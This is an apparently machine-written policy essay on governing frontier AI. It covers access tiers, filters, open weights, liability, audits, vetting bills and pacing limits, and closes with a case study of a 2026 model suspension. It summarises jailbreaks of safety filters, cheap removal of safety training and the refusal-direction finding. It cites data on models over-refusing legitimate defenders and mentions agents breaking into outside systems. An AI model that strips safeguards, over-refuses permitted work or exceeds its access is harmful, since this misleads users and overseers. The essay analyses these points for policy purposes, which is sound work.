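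OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, set out a different approach. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identities, with stricter checks for more sensitive functions. Users in the top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with the roughly 40 organisations it counted in Anthropic's programme.

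Published criteria are fairer than private negotiation, and automatic checks can handle far more applicants. OpenAI was taking a smaller risk, though, because it rated GPT-5.4 one level below Critical for cyber and believed its safeguards were good enough for broad use. Its scheme is a good one for governments to copy once a developer can monitor users and cut off those who abuse their access.

Anthropic has since introduced a form of limited access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions, such as to build an attack. This reaches many more defenders at little extra risk, but it is less useful to a specialist who needs to experiment with the model directly.

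Another objection to narrow access is that developers learn how to make AI safe to use partly by seeing many people use it. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball argues that developers can't design good safeguards by thought alone, just as nobody could have invented the cybersecurity industry when software was new. He also worries that a small group with exclusive access would mostly be people who are already powerful.

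Fable 5's biology filter offers a partial test. Anthropic released the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked, and by August a refined filter had cut these blocks by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The early release clearly helped users in other fields. The episode is weaker evidence for Ball's claim about learning, since Anthropic attributes the improvement to rewritten rules, expert advice and new training data, not to lessons from millions of conversations.

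### When filters refuse the wrong people

Fable's filters are separate AI systems that check each request. If one detects a risky subject, a less capable model usually answers instead. In Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, an Anthropic manager explained that a college student who asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in software gets an answer from an older model. Some requests get no answer, according to Anthropic's help pages.

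Defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them, so their requests are hard to tell from an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help in 12.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 43.8 per cent for requests to strengthen a system against attack and 34.3 per cent for requests to analyse malicious software.

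The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6 per cent of other requests. When the researchers removed the explanation, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who also make them. This is a good argument for identity checks, which let a developer verify a user's account instead of relying on a claim in the prompt that the model can't verify.

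The models in the study are old, and newer filters may be more accurate, but the trade-off remains. When Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's cyber filter after the June suspension, it accepted more false alarms in routine programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Attackers who use an open-weight model without safeguards avoid this burden.

### What outside researchers need

People who study AI safety outside the large companies can't do all their work through a chat window. Some need the weights for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by reading and altering its internal calculations. Some need access to the same version of a model for a year or more, so that others can repeat their experiments. Others need permission to attack a model's safeguards, which a developer's terms of service may forbid.

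Restrictions make models harder to study and to use in research. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that outsiders had only a few days with Fable 5 before its suspension. That is too short for almost any serious study. Two months after the model's release, Anthropic said it still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it passed questions about subjects such as virology to Opus 5, though Opus 5 was a reasonable substitute for many tasks.

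Fear of punishment can also discourage research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that some researchers worried about losing their accounts or being sued for testing safeguards in good faith. They proposed a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to punish such work if the researcher followed agreed rules. They considered companies' own access programmes a poor replacement because the company chooses who takes part.

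Several schemes now exist, but they mostly serve people a developer has approved. Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program, which supports new benchmarks among other work, and a verification programme for life scientists. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to take all good-faith reports of security flaws seriously, but the policy excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions, such as Iran, which leaves them no official way to report a flaw.

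European rules go further for professional evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give external evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning. Evaluators need both because a filter can hide a dangerous ability. Academics still don't get the model's weights under these rules.

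### Why open weights are different

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't withdraw them once other people have copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. The developer can't patch copies on other people's computers, and one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else.

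Safeguards on open models are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 examples to remove a model's safety training. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further on harmless data. The largest open models require expensive computers, however, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

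Under the framework, developers of open models should act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed ones. The Chinese company Z.ai helped write the framework, which sets a stricter standard than Z.ai's recent releases would suggest. Z.ai made the open models that scored badly on safeguards and produced cheap attacks on Firefox.

Open models have been essential to safety research. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) showed that strings of text generated to overcome the safeguards of open models often worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. Companies therefore learned about a weakness in their closed models from research that required access to the weights of open ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) traced refusals in 13 open models to a single pattern in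 each model's internal activity. Erasing that pattern largely stopped the model from refusing. The discovery explains why safeguards are so fragile, but it also gave attackers a quick way to remove them.

Open models also let clinics keep patients' records private by running a model on their own computers, and let security teams adapt a model without asking a company for permission. In 2024 a US government review found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but the cheap attacks on Firefox now make it harder to defend for the strongest open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that the federal framework nevertheless exempts open models.

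*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes options between full release and secrecy. Developers could let only verified researchers download a dangerous model, or let them experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The sandbox is much safer, because weights given to selected people can leak, which makes sharing them nearly as irreversible as publishing them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

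### How far filtering the training data helps

Safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, whereas data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it, by removing dangerous material from the training data. If filtering works, an attacker who strips out an open model's safeguards gains much less.

The best evidence concerns biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. These models knew much less about biological threats but did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted an attempt to restore that knowledge with 300 million tokens of further training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request, which limits the protection when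 a model can search the web. The models were far smaller than today's frontier models.

Hacking skills are harder to remove. Moonshot took material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model of October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

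This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can understand a large program and find ordinary mistakes in it can also find many security flaws, and no developer wants to remove that ability. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous comes from a much narrower set of texts. Governments should encourage filtering for biology but shouldn't treat it as a reason to skip cyber tests.

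### A checklist for judging a restriction

An official or critic can judge most restrictions with five questions. Project Glasswing does well on some of them and badly on others.

1. How long will it last, and what will end it? Glasswing had no fixed end date. Anthropic made a general release depend on better safeguards, and released Fable 5 nine weeks after the programme began. A government restriction should expire by default unless officials give new evidence for renewing it.
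2. Who gets in, and can an applicant predict the answer? Anthropic published part of its reasoning, including the number of people an attack could affect and the need to meet its security requirements. OpenAI's identity checks are easier to predict.
3. Can someone appeal? *Expanding Project Glasswing* mentions no way to challenge a refusal. Appeals matter more when a government does the choosing, because a rejected company can't simply go to a competitor of the government.
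4. Is there an exemption for research? It should cover independent researchers as well as evaluators the developer has chosen, protect good-faith tests of safeguards, and keep a model available long enough for others to repeat the work.
5. When will equivalent open models make the restriction pointless? At the six- to seven-month lag in cyber ability, they would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which gives a date between December 2026 and June 2027. Better software for directing models could bring the date forward. Schneier on Security describes a Prague company that reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cyber results with a much smaller model, although repeating a known result is easier than achieving it first. Officials should estimate the date at the start and revise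 it as they test new open models, because after it passes, the restriction mainly burdens defenders.

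## Whether a lighter or a stricter measure would do better

A measure is excessive if a lighter one would protect people as well, and inadequate if a stricter one would prevent much more harm at an acceptable cost. Both judgements depend on the difference between two measures, so comparing a proposal only with doing nothing can mislead. Suppose that audits would prevent $300 million of expected harm per release at a cost of $20 million, while mandatory vetting would prevent $400 million at a cost of $150 million. Vetting is much better than doing nothing, but audits are the better choice here because vetting costs $130 million more and prevents only $100 million more harm.

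### Liability and existing law

The lightest option adds no safety rules. Developers release what they like, victims sue them, and the police pursue people who use a model to commit crimes. Its main attraction is that nobody in government has to know how to make a model safe. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for the cheapest effective precautions, and it knows its own model better than a regulator does.

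The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules have the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause or probably wouldn't be held responsible for it.

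Whether liability is enough for frontier AI depends on the harm. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the victim was easy to identify and OpenAI could afford to compensate it. But a company worth $100 billion that causes a $2 trillion catastrophe can pay at most 5 per cent of the damage, so it has a financial reason to treat the risk as a twentieth of its true size. Victims of a biological attack would also have to prove that the attacker couldn't have carried it out without the model, which would be difficult if the attacker had also used textbooks and other models.

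Congress could make lawsuits easier to win. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a new federal right to sue, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm. Under product liability, a victim can often win by showing that the product was defective, without proving that the company was careless. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which suits accidents like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Neither bill would ensure that a company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Hawley seems to think lawsuits aren't enough, since he has also sponsored a bill for compulsory government testing.

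### Published frameworks and incident reports

California's S.B. 53 is the oldest of the state laws that make developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind it. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed. S.B. 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions but must disclose the evidence behind them so that government bodies can check their claims.

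In the year after California passed S.B. 53, New York and Illinois adopted similar laws, and AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. S.B. 53 has applied only since January and is meant to reveal risks, so these incidents don't show that it failed. But there is no good evidence yet that it has reduced harm. California still has to settle basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

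Ziosi et al. want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow for this. Theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a foreign government's database without hurting anyone, the incident would probably not qualify.

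A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would improve on this. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, points out that three of the four kinds of incident the bill covers require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. Requiring reports of near misses is one of the least burdensome improvements available, because near misses are usually far more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

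The main objection to frameworks is that companies write the rules they have to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. The groups want the government to set binding standards. California's penalties are also small for the largest firms. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a large developer could lose €8.3 million a day in the earlier example of a delay, so a company in a hurry could decide that the fine is worth paying.

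Frameworks and reports cost developers so little that they don't need to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. But information prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and S.B. 53 doesn't give California the power to hold back a model.

### Voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that governments can get most of what they need by asking. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* notes that the US government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against weapons. This gives developers a reason to cooperate. They also benefit if testers find a serious weakness, as AISI did when it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A voluntary arrangement also doesn't need a legal definition of a frontier model, and testers can change their methods without waiting for new legislation. If all the leading laboratories already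 submit their models, a legal requirement may add paperwork without leading to more testing.

In December 2026 the British government rejected mandatory testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to foreign models. The fear is reasonable for a medium-sized market that relies on American companies. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU a Llama model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. But several American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice and still sell their models there. Mandatory testing is riskier for Britain than for the EU because the EU has many more customers. The argument hardly applies to the United States, because American developers can't easily abandon their home market.

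The least careful companies are also the most likely to refuse testing. Suppose eight developers each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model, and two careless ones each have a 5 per cent chance. If only the careless two refuse, the government examines 80 per cent of the models but misses more than half of the total danger. Sexton objects that any laboratory can withdraw at any time, which the government would not accept in other dangerous industries. Similarly, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) calls placing independent monitors inside AI companies a promising idea, but argues that a law is necessary to require it of every company.

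Voluntary testing is probably adequate as long as every developer with a dangerous model takes part. A government that relies on it should therefore have a stricter measure ready in case a developer refuses.

### Audits by independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor, licensed or certified by government, that checks an AI developer's safety practices. Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers IVOs to a government inspectorate because IVOs could pay specialists far more than the civil service does, buy computing power quickly and use AI to audit a developer continuously. Foreign governments might also trust a private auditor more than an American government agency, which could spare developers a separate inspection in each market. Ball imagines separate IVOs for cyber risks, biological risks and the use of AI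 to build better AI.

Ball suggests several ways to give a certificate value. The government could require one, buy only from certified companies, or protect those companies from some lawsuits. Insurers and corporate customers might demand a certificate anyway. Protection from lawsuits is the riskiest incentive, because a lenient auditor could let a developer keep a dangerous practice, and the developer would then have less reason to worry about paying for the damage.

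The FRONTIER Act would write IVOs into law. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties in the July version:

- **Every frontier developer**, meaning one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, would report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys it.
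- **Large developers** would also publish a safety framework, join a public register and undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they follow the framework. This tier begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.
- **Very large developers** would also hire an IVO to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The IVO could see their unredacted records at any time. This tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

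Under the July version, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits and $9 billion in expected harm would pass, even if a $10 million safeguard could remove most of the harm. Legislators could fix this by adding a duty to take cheap precautions.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, because it leaves technical standards out of the law and can adapt as models change. Critics and supporters disagree about who should check models while the methods are immature. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody yet knows when a model has had enough testing, and that licensing private auditors would draw money and talent into answering that question. A few small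 groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access to models they can negotiate.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* draws the opposite conclusion. It recommends that, because there is no mature market for such audits, the government do them first and gradually hand them over to auditors it has approved. A legally required audit will be of little use if the auditors are still inventing their tests when it is due. Government auditing therefore looks necessary at first, though it would require much more capacity than CAISI has now.

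A more lasting problem is that the developer pays the auditor. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps. An auditor that fails a client may lose the contract. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, losing one as a client could ruin the auditor.

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories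 they audited cut their pollution.

A government could collect fees from developers, assign the independent verification organizations (IVOs) itself, and pay a second team to check a sample of their findings. AI audits are harder to repeat than smoke measurements, but most of this remedy would still work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has weaker protections. It has each developer hire its own IVO, though it forbids material misrepresentation and requires a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent.

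Ball admits that auditors would at first mostly check whether companies follow their own frameworks. He argues that the companies are best placed to write the first standards, and that auditors working inside them would learn enough to improve those standards. This is plausible if the auditors can share what they learn across companies.

### Mandatory vetting with power to block

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But as Sexton points out, the Act doesn't require anyone to decide before each release whether the model is safe enough. Sexton's August 2026 proposal for Third Way would require that decision. A model that failed would stay off the market, though any block would be temporary and reversible where possible. Trusted defenders of essential systems would get early access to models that passed.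 Either CAISI or IVOs could run the vetting.

The idea predates the current dispute. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

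*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills as of December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden those laws, which was one of the main complaints in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

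| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Stage | Revised version of the July bill | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| Who evaluates | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Set through licensing | Binding |
| Release | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Only with approval | After testing, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it |
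| Use inside the company | Emergency orders can restrict it (July version) | – | Testing before internal use |

None of the three is law, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She argues that developers should show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

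Critics of vetting worry first that it will be slow. Sexton concedes that laboratories release models every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The effect of slow reviews depends on what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Suppose one team takes three weeks to review a model, so it can finish about 17 a year, and developers submit 24. After a year, seven models are waiting, and the last of them will need another 21 weeks. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the public can't use those models until the reviews are done. Under a law that only lets the government block releases, the seven models may come out without a review, so the staff shortage can lead to false clearances.

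The other serious objection is that officials who control releases could misuse that power politically, punishing a company that has criticised the president or helping one whose owner is a donor. Sexton acknowledges that this administration or a later one could do so, and suggests that leaving the decision to IVOs might give some protection. The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act show how a law could limit the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each order would have to explain its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary found a risk again. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic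 risk.

These protections work only against wrongful blocks. A company has every reason to sue if the government wrongly blocks its model, but nobody is likely to sue when officials wrongly clear a favoured company's model. Publishing the reasons for clearances would help, as would letting an outside auditor appeal to Congress or an inspector general.

Another drawback of the SAFE AI Act is its delay. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AISI's February estimate still holds, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time.

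A power to block releases is easiest to justify as a backstop to routine audits, with short deadlines and court review. Requiring advance approval for every release is harder to justify while tests produce so many false alarms and the tester may not have enough staff to finish on time.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

All the measures so far let developers build whatever they like. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' abilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

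Supporters of such limits argue that some dangers arise before release, such as an AI system improving itself inside a company, and that defences need time to catch up. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Whitesides backs a much lighter first step, a bill that would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

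OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since gone further. On 30 November, they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

Any such agreement needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

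perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity. A limit could therefore forbid models with a perplexity below some level on a fixed set of texts.

Calculating perplexity takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to build dangerous tasks. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan objects that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so it could become more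 dangerous while staying within the limit. The objection seems decisive against using perplexity alone, though officials could combine it with tests of particular abilities.

The evidence on slowing down is thin, but it suggests that one company can't achieve much alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimated effect is small because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, as does all work at its competitors. A limit would have to bind all the leading American laboratories to make a large difference, and would have to bind Chinese ones as well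 to last for years.

A limit on the rate of progress also differs from a fixed review period because the delay it causes keeps growing. If it halved the rate, the public would be six months behind after one year and a year behind after two. Such a large burden needs strong evidence of an unusually severe danger. It makes sense to give a regulator the power to impose limits and to start measuring now, since the measures will take time to develop, but to impose limits only when models show danger signs that the law or the regulator has set in advance.

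### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear power

Advocates of vetting often point out that governments approve other dangerous products before use. Sexton compares AI with cars, medicine and nuclear energy. Drugs, aircraft and reactors do need approval, but cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly checks them afterwards and orders recalls.

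Frontier AI is most like nuclear power and aviation in that it can harm people who aren't customers. A reactor accident can harm people who never bought the reactor's electricity, an aircraft can crash into a town, and a hacker can use a model to attack a hospital that has never paid for AI. Customers have little reason to pay a company to protect strangers, and they usually can't judge the danger themselves. This supports imposing compulsory safety duties of some kind rather than relying on market pressure.

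Frontier AI models are released on a much shorter timescale than drugs or nuclear plants. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months, which is tolerable for a product that may sell for more than a decade. The best closed AI models lead the open ones by only about three months, so a ten-month review would far outlast that lead. A nuclear plant takes many years to build, so its regulator can examine a design slowly without delaying much else. AI regulators have to work in weeks and assess updates without starting again each time.

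Another difference is that AI models can be copied. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, but no regulator can recall every copy of an open-weight model.

Aircraft regulators also have an established standard to test against. Engineers have to show that a failure likely to destroy a large airliner would occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they have decades of data on how parts fail. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI models or an agreed way to measure one, so a regulator that approved models today would have to invent the standard while applying it. The 737 MAX also shows that the value of approval depends on how well the checking is done, since the American regulator had delegated much of the plane's certification work to Boeing's own employees.

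American law limits how much nuclear reactor operators must pay after an accident, because no operator could insure against the worst case. It relies on strict regulation to prevent such a disaster. The same reasoning favours combining measures for AI, with lawsuits for accidents that a company can pay for and audits and emergency powers for larger ones.

| Option | Harm it addresses best | Burden | What can be reversed |
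|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and existing law | Accidents with an identifiable victim and a developer able to pay | Low until someone sues | Money can make up for small losses but not for a catastrophe |
| Published frameworks and incident reports | Risks and near misses that companies would otherwise hide | Low | Legislators can easily tighten or drop the duties |
| Voluntary testing | Cyber risks and weak safeguards at companies that cooperate | Low to moderate | Either side can stop at any time |
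| Audits by IVOs | Careless practices, including those before release | Moderate and continuous | Government can replace a bad auditor |
| Mandatory vetting with power to block | Dangerous models from any developer the law covers | High if reviews are slow or often wrong | Officials can lift a block but can't recall open weights they wrongly cleared |
| Limits on capability growth | AI that improves itself, and abilities that outpace defences | Very high, and rising with time | Officials can lift a limit but can't restore lost time or a lost lead |

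## A real decision judged: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. American law doesn't require such an order to pass the European three-part test, but the test is useful for identifying what was wrong with this one. Officials had a serious concern and some reason to act quickly, but their order was much broader than the danger they could point to, and they gave the company almost no chance to correct them.

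### Eighteen days in June

Most of the dates come from Anthropic, including from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which it published the same evening. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the rest for Fortune in *The week that changed AI*.

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5, with its filters, to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Project Glasswing partners.
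- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. Amazon had already told Anthropic.
- **12 June:** At about 1 pm Washington time, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5.21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 pm both were offline.
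- **26 June:** Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations. Fable stayed off.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls, and users had Fable back the next day.

It is fair to count the whole shutdown as a burden of the order, even though the letter did not require a complete one. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials who know these rules should have expected a complete shutdown.

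### Where the two accounts differ

The government's side comes mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, who was advising Trump. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* both present it alongside the company's replies.

| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials agree to the launch? | The launch was the first test of Trump's June order, and Anthropic failed to honour the order | Officials knew the date in advance and explicitly approved |
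| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, after officials had spent hours asking | No, and officials gave it no details at first |

The accounts of the refusal conflict less than they seem to. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials who wanted the model down that afternoon could reasonably call this a refusal, but it was also a reasonable response from someone who had not seen the evidence.

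Anthropic's claim about approval may be a little too strong. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says only that the government had not objected. Still, CEPA, a Washington think tank, says both the American and British governments reviewed Fable before its launch, so the model did not take officials by surprise.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected someone in China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan add that the government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which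 denied any such link. Anthropic says it cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

This second motive matters for judging the order because it means officials used one order for two different problems, and it suited neither well. A leak to China would be a reason to restrict who gets Mythos, while a hole in Fable's filters would be a reason to repair them.

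### Did the order reduce the risk?

Keeping attackers away from a model that hacks better than nearly all human experts is a legitimate aim. Whether the order was a suitable way to pursue it depends on the marginal risk from leaving Fable online.

The jailbreak seems to have given attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. A criminal who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have got this help from another model the next day, in some cases from a Chinese company outside Lutnick's authority.

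Anthropic has a stake in this finding, but other evidence supports it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic gave her the report and could choose whom to show it to. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the filters from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But a White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", which they have not published.

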